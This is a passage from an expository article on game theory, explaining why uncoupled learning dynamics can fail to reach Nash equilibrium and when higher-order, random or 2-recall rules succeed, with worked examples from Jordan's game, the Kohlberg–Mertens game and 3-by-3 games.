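Suppose that some uncoupled dynamic is Nash-convergent for all games with parameters close to 1. If b_3 rises from 1 to 1.1 and the other two parameters stay at 1, the equilibrium moves from (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) to about (0.524, 0.5, 0.5). The dynamic must be at rest there, so player 1's rate of change is zero. But player 1's payoff function is the same as in Jordan's game. Since the dynamic is uncoupled, her rate of change at (0.524, 0.5, 0.5) must also be zero in Jordan's game, where this profile is not an equilibrium.

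Other values of b_3 near 1 give the same result for other values of x_1 near one half. So in Jordan's game, if player 1 is slightly away from one half while the other two players are at one half, she does not move back. She cannot tell that 0.524, for example, is wrong, because it would be her equilibrium value if player 3 had slightly different payoffs.

A small change in x_1 therefore has no effect on player 1's own rate of change at the equilibrium, so the first diagonal entry of the Jacobian is zero. The same argument applies to the other two players, so the whole diagonal is zero. The sum of the diagonal entries, called the trace, equals the sum of the eigenvalues, so the eigenvalues also sum to zero. If they all had negative real parts, as the stability condition requires, their sum would be negative. The dynamic therefore cannot meet the condition.

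Player 2's payoffs determine player 3's equilibrium probability, so varying b_2 as well as b_3 can move the equilibrium to any nearby profile with x_2 equal to one half. Player 1 must be at rest at all of these profiles. Near the equilibrium she can therefore respond only to deviations by player 2, and the Jacobian has at most three nonzero entries.

| Effect on the rate of change of | Deviation in x_1 | Deviation in x_2 | Deviation in x_3 |
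|---|---|---|---|
| **x_1** | 0 | c | 0 |
| **x_2** | 0 | 0 | d |
| **x_3** | e | 0 | 0 |

The eigenvalues of this matrix are the solutions of λ³ = cde. With c = d = e = 1, they are 1 and −1/2 ± 0.87i. The eigenvalue 1 corresponds to equal deviations by all three players. If everyone plays L with probability 0.51, the deviation of 0.01 grows by a factor of about 2.7 per unit of time, reaching about 0.07 after two units.

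With these values each player moves towards L when the next player does, even though the players are trying to mismatch. If instead c = d = e = −1, each player moves away from what the next player is doing, and the eigenvalues are −1 and 1/2 ± 0.87i. Equal deviations now die out, but unequal ones spiral outwards, growing by about 65 per cent per unit of time. Some eigenvalue has a positive real part whether cde is positive or negative.

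If cde is zero, all three eigenvalues are zero and the linear approximation does not determine where play goes. The theorem's stability condition excludes such dynamics, but the theorem does not prove that they fail to converge. It therefore may not rule out a dynamic that approaches the equilibrium more slowly than exponentially.

Hart and Mas-Colell note that the zero trace depends little on the details of Jordan's game. It appears at any completely mixed equilibrium (one in which every player uses every action with positive probability), provided the family includes suitable nearby games. Toonsi and Shamma (2026), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, found it in the replicator dynamic, a standard model of evolution in which the probability of an action rises when it earns more than the player's average. No completely mixed equilibrium can be exponentially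 stable under that dynamic.

### A second game, with strict incentives

Hart and Mas-Colell's other example has only one equilibrium, at which each player strictly prefers her own action to every alternative. The impossibility therefore does not depend on players being indifferent at equilibrium, as they are in Jordan's game, where indifference might explain why nobody corrects a deviation.

Two players each choose a point in a disk. Each wants to be as close as possible to a certain function of the other's point. Near the centre, this function doubles a point's distance from the centre, so if player 2 is at z, player 1 wants to be at 2z, and vice versa. Further out, the function also rotates points, so the only equilibrium is for both players to choose the centre.

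Suppose player 2 stays at a point z near the centre. Player 1 cannot tell whether player 2 wants to be at twice her position or has payoffs that make z his best choice wherever she goes nearby. In the second case the equilibrium is (2z, z), and a Nash-convergent dynamic must bring player 1 to 2z if she starts close to it. Because the dynamic is uncoupled, she must behave the same way in the original game. Any uncoupled dynamic that converges to Nash equilibrium in this family of games must therefore move players towards their best replies, even though Hart and Mas-Colell did not assume this.

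That behaviour prevents convergence when each player's best reply is twice the other's position. Suppose both start at the same point, 0.01 from the centre, and move towards their best replies at a speed equal to the remaining distance. Their best replies are 0.02 from the centre, so both move outwards, and their distance from the centre grows in proportion to e^t. For any other dynamic that meets the conditions, Hart and Mas-Colell use the coefficients of the characteristic equation to show that at least one eigenvalue has a positive real part. They later posted a note online listing the three cases to check in the last step, which differ in how many of the four eigenvalues are real.

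### What the theorem changed

The earlier failures, such as those of fictitious play and best-reply dynamics, could have been due to the players' short-sighted pursuit of payoffs or to their lack of information. The 2003 theorem shows that the lack of information is enough to cause failure, at least for smooth deterministic dynamics that depend only on the current profile.

Jordan's game also shows how Aumann and Brandenburger's conditions for being in equilibrium differ from what players need to reach one. At the profile (0.524, 0.5, 0.5), only player 1 is away from her equilibrium probability, but she is indifferent between her actions because player 2 is at one half. Player 3 is at his equilibrium probability, yet only he has a reason to move, since player 1 plays L more often than R. The players know enough between them to verify that a profile is an equilibrium, but when it is not, the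 player who sees this may not be the one who has to change.

Uncoupled players can nevertheless reach correlated equilibria, for example by regret matching. In Jordan's game, suppose a mediator picks uniformly at random from the six profiles in which the three players don't all choose the same action, and privately tells each player what to play. If player 1 is told L, the profile is (L, L, R), (L, R, L) or (L, R, R), so player 2 is playing R with probability two thirds and player 1's best reply is L. Likewise, every other instruction is a best reply for the player who receives it. Everyone gets 2/3 on average, compared with 1/2 in the Nash equilibrium.

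This correlated equilibrium also remains an equilibrium when the hidden parameters change, provided they all stay between 1/2 and 2. A player told to play L expects 2b_i/3 from obeying and 1/3 from disobeying, while a player told to play R expects 2/3 from obeying and b_i/3 from disobeying. Within that range, every player therefore wants to obey. The Nash equilibrium, by contrast, changes whenever any parameter changes, and the player whose strategy must change does not know that parameter.

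Hart and Mas-Colell found it striking that uncoupled players can be sure of reaching correlated equilibrium, which involves coordination, but not Nash equilibrium, which does not. They tentatively proposed a "Coordination Conservation Law", under which there must be some coordination either in the equilibrium or in the process that leads to it. In regret matching, the players' shared record of joint play provides some of this coordination. The law is a suggestive idea rather than a theorem, and results for players with more memory complicate it.

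### Giving the players extra variables

Hart and Mas-Colell ended their paper by noting that a differential equation lets players use the past only as far as the current state reflects it. In 2005 Jeff Shamma and Gürdal Arslan gave the players extra variables to track, and found uncoupled dynamics that do converge to the equilibrium of Jordan's game. Toonsi and Shamma call such dynamics higher-order in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium - Except When They Do* (2023).

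In the simplest version, each player observes her payoff vector p, which lists what each of her actions would earn against the others' current mixed actions. She also keeps a running average z that follows p with a short delay. She uses the gap between p and z to estimate how fast p is changing and forecast it a little way ahead. She then responds to this forecast instead of to p.

In the version of Jordan's game with c = d = e = −1, deviations spiral outwards. If all three players forecast one unit of time ahead and their running averages adjust very quickly, the eigenvalues −1 and 1/2 ± 0.87i become approximately −1/2 and −1/2 ± 0.87i. The running averages add three more eigenvalues, also with negative real parts, so the equilibrium becomes stable, although no player has learned anything about the others' payoff functions.

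The earlier proof fails because the Jacobian now includes the running averages, and its trace no longer has to be zero. A player's mixed action still has no direct effect on its own rate of change, so those diagonal entries remain zero. But a running average falls when it is too high and rises when it is too low, which makes the other diagonal entries negative.

Play can converge to the equilibrium even if only one player forecasts. It did so in a simulation by Toonsi and Shamma in which player 1 used a form of anticipation and the others adjusted in the direction of higher payoffs. It still converged after they added random numbers to all the payoffs, with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.5. They also tried paying the players for matching, which leaves the equilibrium at one half as long as these payments are below 1. Play still converged with payments of about 0.39, 0.14 and 0.14 to the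 three players, but not with payments of 0.88, 0.43 and 0.75.

They proved that in games whose payoffs are sums of pairwise interactions, every isolated, completely mixed equilibrium has some higher-order uncoupled dynamic that converges to it from all nearby starting points. The 2026 paper extends this to all finite games that meet a regularity condition, which almost all do. Both proofs treat the players as separate controllers of one machine, each with its own sensor and lever, and apply a known test for whether such controllers can stabilise the machine without communicating.

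Toonsi and Shamma show that each of their uncoupled dynamics also works in all games sufficiently close to the one it was designed for. This matters because uncoupledness does not restrict play in a single known game, so a separate uncoupled dynamic for every game would mean little by itself. The 2003 theorem ruled out success in even the smallest neighbourhood of Jordan's game. The obstacle in that game was therefore the combination of uncoupledness with the restriction to the current mixed profile, not uncoupledness alone.

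### No setting works everywhere

A good choice of the forecasting horizon and the other parameters still depends on the game, and Toonsi and Shamma don't explain how players could find it.

For the three forecasters, the choice is sensitive to the scale of a player's payoffs. Multiplying all of player 1's payoffs in Jordan's game by a positive constant k doesn't change which actions are best, but it makes her respond k times as strongly. With a horizon of one unit and fast running averages, the equilibrium is stable only if k lies between 1/8 and 8. Below 1/8 the forecasts are too weak to stop the spiral, and above 8 the players overreact to them.

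Toonsi and Shamma proved in 2023 that something similar happens to all linear higher-order versions of gradient play, a broad class of dynamics in which players adjust in the direction of higher payoffs. If such a dynamic is exponentially stable at the equilibrium of Jordan's game, rescaling player 1's payoffs by some sufficiently large number makes the equilibrium unstable, and so does rescaling them by some sufficiently small one.

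The 2026 paper has a stronger result that also covers nonlinear dynamics. It concerns pairs of four-player games in which the players have the same payoff matrices but face different opponents. In one game the players form a circle, as in Jordan's game. In the other, players 1 and 4 play each other and players 2 and 3 play each other. In an example with four actions per player, both games have an equilibrium in which everyone plays each action with probability one quarter. Toonsi and Shamma proved that no higher-order dynamic of their kind can be exponentially stable at this equilibrium in both games. Stability in both would require the determinants of the two games' Jacobians to have the same sign, but the Jacobians differ only by an odd number of column swaps, so the signs are opposite.

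Both results apply to players who respond only to the stream of payoffs and make no other use of their own payoff functions. This is more restrictive than Hart and Mas-Colell's uncoupledness. An uncoupled player could notice that her payoffs are ten times as large as usual and divide them by ten. She could also see from her payoff function whether player 2 or player 4 affects her, and adjust accordingly. So the results show that no single payoff-driven dynamic works in every game, but they leave open whether a higher-order rule that makes full use of each player's own payoff function could do better.

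Some mixed equilibria can also be reached only through behaviour that few people would call learning. In the coordination game from the first section, higher-order players can converge to the equilibrium in which both choose L half the time. Toonsi and Shamma proved that the extra variables of such players must be unstable by themselves, meaning that they can grow without limit even when the payoffs are constant. Such a player may fail to settle on the better action even if the same action is always better.

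### Dropping uncoupledness

If players know one another's payoffs, they can calculate an equilibrium in advance and move straight towards it. This works in Jordan's game, where the players only have to move towards playing each action with probability one half. Whether it works in every game depends on the definition of convergence, and the literature uses several.

Milionis and colleagues place no limit on what the players know. Their dynamics can be any continuous, deterministic movement through the mixed profiles, in continuous or discrete time, that stays at rest at every Nash equilibrium. They define convergence using a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to each profile. The number must fall whenever play is not at an equilibrium, and it must be the same at any two equilibria connected by a continuous path of equilibria.

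"Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium" proved that at least one game has no convergent dynamic in this sense. The game comes from Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens. Each cell gives the row player's payoff, then the column player's.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Centre** | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

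The game has six pure equilibria: (Top, Left), (Top, Right), (Centre, Right), (Centre, Middle), (Bottom, Middle) and (Bottom, Left). Each differs from the next, and the last from the first, in only one player's action, and that player is indifferent between the two actions. Every mixture of those two actions is also an equilibrium, so the equilibria form a closed loop with six sides.

The proof by Milionis and colleagues uses algebraic topology, but a picture conveys the main idea. The set of all mixed profiles has no holes, so one can stretch a surface across the loop like a soap film on a wire. Points on the loop don't move under the dynamic because they are equilibria. If all play converges in the required sense, there is a time by which every point of the surface has moved into a thin tube around the loop. The surface would then span the loop without leaving the tube, which is impossible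 because the hole in the middle of the loop lies outside the tube.

### What the definition requires

Even so, some dynamics lead players in the Kohlberg–Mertens game to an equilibrium from every starting point. Milionis and colleagues discuss an example that came up in conversations with Gil Kalai and, separately, Venkat Anantharam. If the film is pictured as a flat disk, every point inside it moves straight up until it reaches the edge. Points outside the film move towards it, and every path ends at an equilibrium.

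A point just above the bottom of the disk, however, starts next to one equilibrium and crosses the whole disk to reach another. Points closer to the bottom edge take longer to move away from it, so no single time is long enough for all of them to arrive. The Lyapunov function would have to decrease from the bottom to the top, but it must have the same value at both because they belong to the same connected set of equilibria. The dynamic therefore fails the definition even though every path converges.

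*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work, used a different definition. Under it, arbitrarily small nudges must be able to return play to its starting point if that point is a Nash equilibrium, and only then. The upward-moving disk fails this test too, because once play has reached the edge, tiny nudges can carry it round the loop to the bottom, from where it crosses the disk again.

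*On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) compares the possible definitions. In the table, a game is nondegenerate if it lacks certain ties in payoffs. Almost all games are nondegenerate, and the equilibria of a nondegenerate game are isolated points.

| Definition | What the dynamic must do | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| A | Approach some Nash equilibrium from every starting point | Possible in every game |
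| B | Also have a Lyapunov function that falls whenever play is not at an equilibrium | Possible in every game |
| C | Also stay at rest at every equilibrium, with a Lyapunov function that is constant on each connected set of equilibria | Impossible in the Kohlberg–Mertens game, possible in every nondegenerate game |

Moving in a straight line to a chosen equilibrium satisfies definitions A and B, with the remaining distance as the Lyapunov function. The players can also rest at the other equilibria if they slow down as their possible gains from switching shrink and stop when nobody can gain. Only the last part of definition C creates the impossibility. Hart and Mas-Colell's definition corresponds to A with rest at the equilibrium, plus their condition on the eigenvalues. Each of their games has only one equilibrium, so the problem of connected equilibria does not arise.

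For approximate equilibrium, the impossibility extends to games without ties. In the Kohlberg–Mertens game, with payoffs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the set of ε-equilibria still has a hole through it for ε up to about 0.09. Small changes in the payoffs do not close the hole, so the result holds for a region of games, most of them without ties. But the result requires the dynamic to be at rest at every ε-equilibrium, so players would have to stay put even when they could gain a little by changing strategy. Milionis and colleagues acknowledge that this is harder to justify than resting at an exact equilibrium.

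### Equilibria that are hard to compute

In games without ties, then, fully informed players can always converge by heading for one chosen equilibrium. The difficulty is finding it. No known algorithm finds a Nash equilibrium of every game in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some power of the game's size. The problem is among the hardest in a class called PPAD, so such an algorithm would make every problem in that class solvable in polynomial time (P = PPAD), which most computer scientists doubt is possible.

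A dynamic could in principle avoid this difficulty if each small step were easy to calculate, even if convergence took exponentially long. Biggar and colleagues call a dynamic locally tractable if, at any profile, players can calculate the next step in polynomial time. They asked whether such a dynamic could converge in every game, and obtained three partial answers.

If players always move straight toward one equilibrium, local tractability (being able to compute each step in polynomial time) would imply P = PPAD. The direction of a single step defines a line that contains an equilibrium, and Biggar and colleagues show how to find an equilibrium on a given line in polynomial time. Computing one step would therefore be enough to find an equilibrium in polynomial time.

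They also constructed a less transparent dynamic. It divides the space of profiles into regions that each have their own equilibrium, and bends the paths slightly so they join at the borders. Every step points exactly at an equilibrium if the game has only one, but a step from a randomly chosen point almost never does if there are several. Calculating a step from a random point and checking whether it points exactly at an equilibrium would therefore almost certainly show whether the equilibrium is unique. That question is NP-hard, so local tractability would give fast randomised algorithms for every problem in NP, which is also thought unlikely.

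The third result covers every dynamic that meets definition B. If the step and the Lyapunov function of such a dynamic were both easy to compute, PPAD would equal CLS, which researchers believe is a smaller class. The result does not rule out a dynamic whose steps are easy to compute but whose Lyapunov function is hard to compute.

Biggar and colleagues conjecture that no such dynamic exists either, unless P = PPAD, but they give a reason to expect that proving this will be difficult. The proofs of their first two results query a supposed dynamic and use the step it returns to solve a hard problem. To test the limits of this method, they describe a contest in which Bob tries to find an approximate equilibrium by asking Alice for the next step at points of his choice. Alice can always reply with tiny steps of a standard dynamic, which Bob could have calculated himself. Afterwards she can describe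 a dynamic that agrees with all her replies and still converges, because it heads straight for an equilibrium everywhere except in very small regions around the points he asked about. If P and PPAD differ, Alice wins, so a proof of the conjecture probably needs another method.

Hart and Mas-Colell's players fail because they lack information that no amount of calculation could supply. The players in these later results know every payoff but may still be unable to compute an equilibrium. Both kinds of result are about deterministic dynamics. Milionis and colleagues point out that players who repeatedly jump to a random profile will eventually come arbitrarily close to an equilibrium, although this may take exponentially long.

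## Random rules that see only the last period

In a game with a pure equilibrium, players who choose at random will eventually play it. If two players have three actions each and the game has one pure equilibrium, uniform random play reaches it with probability 1/9 in each period, so the average wait is nine periods. Players could search at random and stop once they reach an equilibrium.

An uncoupled player cannot recognise an equilibrium alone, so it is hard for her to know when to stop. If she stops whenever she is best-replying, she may stop at a profile that is not an equilibrium, but if she sometimes moves on while best-replying, she will sometimes abandon an equilibrium.

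Hart and Mas-Colell proved in 2006 that no uncoupled, 1-recall, stationary rule guarantees that play almost surely settles on a pure equilibrium in every game that has one. This result is the counterpart, for players who randomise, of their 2003 theorem on smooth adjustment.

### Why a best-replying player cannot move

The proof uses the following two-player game. Each cell lists player 1's payoff, then player 2's.

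| | Player 2: α | Player 2: β | Player 2: γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: α** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Player 1: β** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| **Player 1: γ** | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

When both players choose α or β, the game is matching pennies, and player 1 wants to match. Playing γ against α or β earns 0, and any action earns 1 against γ. The only pure equilibrium is (γ, γ), and exactly one player is best-replying at each of the other eight profiles.

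Suppose that some uncoupled, 1-recall, stationary rule succeeds in every game with a pure equilibrium. Player 1 is best-replying at (α, α). Now keep her payoffs but change player 2's so that he gets 1 for playing α and 0 for anything else, whatever she does. The modified game's only pure equilibrium is (α, α), so play must settle there.

Let q be the probability that player 1 leaves α after (α, α). Under a stationary 1-recall rule, q is the same every time, so the chance that play stays at (α, α) for t more periods is at most (1 − q)^t. If q is positive, this bound shrinks to zero as t grows, and play never settles at (α, α). So q must be zero in the modified game. Since the rule is uncoupled and player 1's payoffs are the same in both games, q must also be zero in the original game.

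The argument needs all three restrictions. If players knew one another's payoffs, player 1 could behave differently in the two games. If she could use the date, q could shrink over time and play might still settle. If she remembered one more period, she could stay after two consecutive visits to (α, α) but not after one, which is enough to solve the problem, as the next section shows. Requiring only convergence in probability does not help, because play that was almost certain to be at the equilibrium would still leave it with probability q.

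The modified game for (α, γ) must account for player 1's indifference among all her actions when player 2 plays γ. If player 2 simply preferred γ, then (β, γ) and (γ, γ) would be equilibria too. Hart and Mas-Colell instead raise player 2's payoff to 2 at both (α, γ) and (γ, α). He then wants to play γ against α, and α against β or γ, so (α, γ) is the only pure equilibrium. Similar changes work at the remaining profiles, so a best-replying player can never move.

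### Play that never reaches the equilibrium

The next table shows who can move at each profile of the original game.

| | Player 2: α | Player 2: β | Player 2: γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: α** | Player 2 | Player 1 | Player 2 |
| **Player 1: β** | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 2 |
| **Player 1: γ** | Player 1 | Player 1 | Nobody |

Suppose play starts at (α, α). Player 1 stays at α, and player 2, who is getting 0, may move. If he moves to β, he is best-replying and only player 1 can move next. If he moves to γ, player 1 is still best-replying at α, so she cannot join him at γ. Only player 2 can move again, so the next profile is (α, α), (α, β) or (α, γ).

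Whatever probabilities the rule assigns, play can never reach (γ, γ) from any of the other eight profiles. If neither player is playing γ, both would have to switch to it at once, but only one can change action. If exactly one is playing γ, the other would have to switch, but only the player already at γ can change action.

The trap depends on a tie in player 1's payoffs. At (α, γ), she could reach the equilibrium by switching to γ, but she already gets 1 and would gain nothing.

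### Two players without ties

If both payoffs at (γ, γ) rise from 1 to 2, γ becomes the only best reply to γ. Each player then has exactly one best reply to every action of the other, so the game is generic. At (α, γ), player 1 is no longer best-replying, so both players can move, and they may both choose γ.

For two-player generic games, Hart and Mas-Colell found a 1-recall rule that always succeeds when a pure equilibrium exists. A player who was best-replying last period repeats her action. Otherwise she picks uniformly at random from all her actions, including the one she just played. We call this rule "stay-or-randomise".

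A pure equilibrium is absorbing under this rule, because everyone there is best-replying. It remains to show that every other profile has some path to an equilibrium. Let (a₁, a₂) be the current profile and (e₁, e₂) a pure equilibrium:

1. At least one player is not best-replying. Suppose it is player 2. With positive probability he plays e₂ while player 1 repeats a₁.
2. If a₁ happens to be e₁, play has reached the equilibrium. If not, player 1 is not best-replying, because e₁ is the only best reply to e₂. With positive probability she now plays e₁ while player 2 repeats e₂.

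The proof uses unique best replies in the second step. In the original game, player 2 can move to γ, but player 1 may then have no reason to switch from α.

If each player has k actions, play reaches an equilibrium within two periods with probability at least 1/k³, so the average wait is at most 2k³ periods. With three actions each, this bound is 54 periods. In the game with payoffs 2, 2 at (γ, γ), the average wait from (α, α) is 24 periods.

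Best reply with inertia fails in the same game. Starting from (α, α), player 2's best reply is β, then player 1's is β, then player 2's is α, and so on. Neither player ever tries γ, because γ is not a best reply to α or β. Stay-or-randomise works because a dissatisfied player sometimes tries an action that would have earned nothing last period.

### Three players without ties

With three players, unique best replies are no longer enough. Hart and Mas-Colell's second example has three players with three actions each. When nobody plays γ, it is a version of Jordan's mismatching game: player 2 wants to differ from player 1, player 3 from player 2, and player 1 from player 3. The payoffs are as follows:

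- If nobody plays γ, a player gets 4 for mismatching and 0 for matching.
- If exactly one player plays γ, that player gets 1. The other two get 3 each if their actions differ and 2 each if they are the same.
- If exactly two players play γ, everyone gets 0.
- If all three play γ, everyone gets 6.

The only pure equilibrium is (γ, γ, γ). Suppose play starts at (α, β, α). Players 2 and 3 are mismatching as they want to, so only player 1 can move. If she moves to β, then only player 2 can move. If she moves to γ, the other two get 3 each. Either would get 2 by matching the other and 0 by joining her at γ, so both are best-replying and again only she can move.

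So at most one player chooses γ in any period. Play stays within 12 of the 27 profiles, where nobody gets more than 4, although everyone would get 6 at the equilibrium. A guarantee has to cover every starting point, so this failure rules one out even though the players can reach the equilibrium from other starting points. At (α, α, α), for example, everyone is dissatisfied, so under stay-or-randomise all three choose γ next period with probability 1/27.

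When players start from (α, β, α), the long-run joint frequencies of play also cannot approach either of the game's two mixed equilibria. In one equilibrium, each player plays α and β with probability one half. In the other, each plays α and β with probability one quarter and γ with probability one half. Both equilibria give positive probability to (α, α, α) and (β, β, β), which players never visit from that starting point.

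### Which sizes of game are safe

Jaggard and colleagues found exactly which numbers of players and actions allow a 1-recall rule to succeed. They needed to examine only stay-or-randomise, because play can follow any path to equilibrium under it that it can follow under a successful rule. Any successful rule must keep best-replying players at their current actions. Stay-or-randomise does this too, and it gives every action positive probability for players who are not best-replying.

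| Players and actions | Can a 1-recall rule succeed in all games? | In all generic games? |
|---|---|---|
| Two players, at least one with two actions | Yes | Yes |
| Two players, each with three or more actions | No | Yes |
| Three players, at least one with two actions | No | Yes |
| Three players, each with three or more actions | No | No |
| Four or more players | No | No |

The search is easier when one player has only two actions, because if she is not best-replying, switching gives her a best reply to the other player's last action. In a two-player game, this is enough to find a path to an equilibrium from every profile, even when there are ties.

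The smallest three-player game in which these rules fail gives each player two actions. If player 3 plays action 1, players 1 and 2 each get 1 for choosing action 1 and 0 for choosing action 2. If player 3 plays action 2, the other two are playing matching pennies. Player 3 always gets 1 from action 2. From action 1, she gets 1 if both others choose action 1 and 0 otherwise. The only pure equilibrium has everyone playing action 1. But if player 3 starts with action 2, it is always a best reply, so she never switches and the others play matching pennies forever.

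Failures carry over from small games to larger ones. If a rule worked for every game with an extra player, a smaller group could use it by pretending to have another player who never wanted to move. Players with few actions can similarly pretend that one action is two. But treating one action as two creates ties, so it does not settle the generic case, for which Jaggard and colleagues built further examples.

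The positive result for three-player generic games in which one player has only two actions treats the other two players as one. If the two-action player's action is fixed and neither of the others has an action that is always best, then under stay-or-randomise those two can get from any profile that is not an equilibrium between them to any other profile. Together they behave like a single player with many actions facing an opponent with two, which is the kind of two-player game that is safe even with ties.

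Randomness matters even with two players and two actions each. Under a successful deterministic rule, a best-replying player would have to stay and a dissatisfied player would have to switch, since otherwise play could get stuck at a non-equilibrium profile. Both players must therefore best-reply every period, but in the coordination game they then alternate forever between the two mismatched profiles. Jaggard and colleagues proved that deterministic 1-recall rules fail for every number of players and actions.

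### How often failure occurs

So for most sizes of game, at least one game defeats every 1-recall rule. Johnston and colleagues asked how common such games are. They considered games without ties and gave equal weight to every way the players could rank the profiles. Only the rankings matter here, since they determine the best replies.

Here, a game is connected if it has a pure equilibrium and, from every other profile, best replies by one player at a time can lead to each pure equilibrium. The coordination game is connected. From (L, R), play reaches (R, R) if player 1 switches and (L, L) if player 2 does. Weak acyclicity requires only a path to some pure equilibrium, so every connected game is weakly acyclic and best reply with inertia succeeds in it.

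Johnston and colleagues proved that, for some positive constants c and δ, if each of n players has at most δ√(n/log n) actions, then at least a 1 − e^(−cn) share of the games with a pure equilibrium are connected. Best reply with inertia therefore fails in at most an exponentially small share of these games. They did not calculate c or δ.

In this theorem, a game is large if it has many players relative to the number of actions each player has. The permitted number of actions grows slowly with the number of players, n. As n rises from 100 to 10,000, √(n/log n) rises only from about 4.7 to about 33. For any fixed number of actions, the condition holds once there are enough players.

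Among games with exactly one pure equilibrium, or any other fixed number of them, the share of connected games also tends to one as the number of players grows. The theorem therefore does not depend on games having several equilibria that play could reach.

Traps like the one in the three-player example are rare because they need several neighbouring profiles at which only one player can move. In a randomly chosen game with k actions per player, each player is best-replying at a given profile with probability 1/k. With three actions each, the probability that exactly one player is dissatisfied is 22 per cent for three players but about 0.03 per cent for ten. In the ten-player game, six or seven players are dissatisfied at a typical profile, so play can leave it in many ways.

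Cycles of best replies, by contrast, are very common. If all but two players keep their actions fixed, the remaining two can cycle with probability at least 1/8, and a game with many players contains a huge number of such pairs. Games without cycles, which include all potential games, therefore make up a vanishing share of games as the number of players grows. Best reply with inertia still usually succeeds because play can leave the cycles.

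However, the share of failures never reaches zero. In the 2023 version of their paper, Johnston and colleagues proved that with n ≥ 4 players, each with k actions, the share of games with a pure equilibrium that are not weakly acyclic is at least k^(−c′n) for some constant c′. So no such theorem for best reply with inertia could show the share of failures shrinking faster than exponentially in n.

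They also simulated small games, drawing ten thousand random games with a pure equilibrium for each of several combinations of players and actions. Nearly all of these games were connected, even with fairly few players and actions.

### Few players with many actions

In their companion paper, Johnston and colleagues kept the number of players fixed and let the number of actions grow. With three or more players, the share of games that are not connected then tends to a small positive number, about 1.3 per cent for three players and 0.002 per cent for four.

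These numbers come from tracing best replies backwards from an equilibrium. Any of the n players can make the last step into it, so the trace starts with n branches, one for each player. Each branch leads back to about n − 1 further branches on average. With three players, that average is about two, and a branch dies out with probability about 0.2. All three branches die out with probability about 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent, in which case only a few profiles lead to that equilibrium.

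A game that is not connected may still have another equilibrium that play can reach from every starting point. Best reply with inertia fails only if there is no such equilibrium. By the same calculation, about 0.5 per cent of three-player games with a pure equilibrium and very many actions lack one.

With two players, each branch leads back to one further branch on average, and such a process always dies out. Almost no two-player game with many actions is weakly acyclic, so best reply with inertia fails in nearly all of them from some starting point. But stay-or-randomise succeeds in every generic two-player game with a pure equilibrium, so for two players the limitation comes from requiring best replies, not from 1-recall.

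Johnston and colleagues combined both papers to prove that the share of games that are connected tends to one as the number of players grows, however many actions each player has. This removes the earlier limit on the number of actions, but the theorem does not guarantee that the share of games that aren't connected shrinks exponentially.

### What the count leaves out

Weighting all games equally is convenient, but the games people play need not resemble a random draw. Potential games, for example, are extremely rare in this count, yet they are a natural model of traffic congestion. Best-replying works well in them, but it might not in other important classes.

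Ties are a more serious omission. They arise naturally when players move in sequence, because two plans that differ only in situations that never occur give the same payoffs. In the 3-by-3 game, the players failed to reach the equilibrium only because of a tie. Little is known about how often games with ties and more than two actions per player are connected.

Connectedness also makes equilibria fragile. If one player makes a mistake at an equilibrium of a generic connected game, best replies can lead from the resulting profile to any equilibrium. Players who keep making occasional mistakes may therefore move from one equilibrium to another.

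Almost sure convergence can be very slow. Twenty players with two actions each have over a million action profiles, and Johnston and colleagues expect that the convergence time of best reply with inertia grows exponentially with the number of players.

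## Random rules that see the last two periods

Under 1-recall, a best-replying player can never change her action, because the current profile might be an equilibrium and she cannot tell a first visit from a second. With one more period of recall, she can. Hart and Mas-Colell used this in 2006 to construct an uncoupled, 2-recall, stationary rule under which play almost surely settles on a pure equilibrium in every game that has one. It works for any number of players and actions, with or without ties. Each player does the following:

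- If the last two profiles were identical and her action was a best reply, she plays it again.
- In every other case, she picks uniformly at random from all her actions.

The 2-recall rule differs from stay-or-randomise only in what a best-replying player does after a new profile. Under stay-or-randomise, she repeats her action, a principle that *Paths to Equilibrium in Games* (2024) calls "win–stay, lose–shift". Under the 2-recall rule, she sometimes switches to another action.

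### Why the rule always succeeds

The state of the Markov chain is now the pair of profiles from the last two periods. The transition from each state depends on whether its two profiles are the same and whether the later one is an equilibrium.

| | Latest profile is an equilibrium | Latest profile is not an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| **Same as the one before** | Everyone plays it again, forever | At least one player randomises |
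| **Different from the one before** | Everyone randomises | Everyone randomises |

A repeated equilibrium is absorbing, because everyone is best-replying. The proof has to find a path to such a state from each of the others:

- If the players have just reached an equilibrium for the first time, everyone randomises. With probability 1/|A| they all happen to choose the same actions again, and play has settled.
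- If they have just reached a new profile that is not an equilibrium, everyone randomises, and with probability at least 1/|A| the next profile is an equilibrium.
- If they have just repeated a profile that is not an equilibrium, at least one player is not best-replying. She randomises, and once she changes her action the last two profiles differ.

Play can therefore settle within three periods from any state, so it eventually does with probability 1. Ties don't prevent this because a player may move to her equilibrium action by chance even when she has no reason to switch, which stay-or-randomise doesn't allow.

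### A repetition as a signal

Hart and Mas-Colell describe the rule as a combination of search and testing. The search is random, and testing begins when everyone sees a profile repeat. Each player then checks her own payoffs, and a dissatisfied player objects by changing her action, which everyone also sees. If nobody objects, the profile repeats again and the next test has the same result. No player can recognise an equilibrium alone, but the repetition makes them all test the same profile at the same time.

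The players need not know that they have reached an equilibrium. A dissatisfied player with three actions picks the same one again with probability 1/3, so the profile can repeat again even when not everyone is content. After each repetition, the players test the profile again.

### The 3-by-3 game again

Suppose two players with 2-recall have just played (α, α) twice in the game that defeats every 1-recall rule. Player 1 is best-replying and stays at α, while player 2 randomises and, say, moves to β. The last two profiles now differ, so both players randomise, and with probability 1/9 they play (γ, γ), the only pure equilibrium. They then randomise again and have a 1/9 chance of repeating (γ, γ), in which case they stay there for good.

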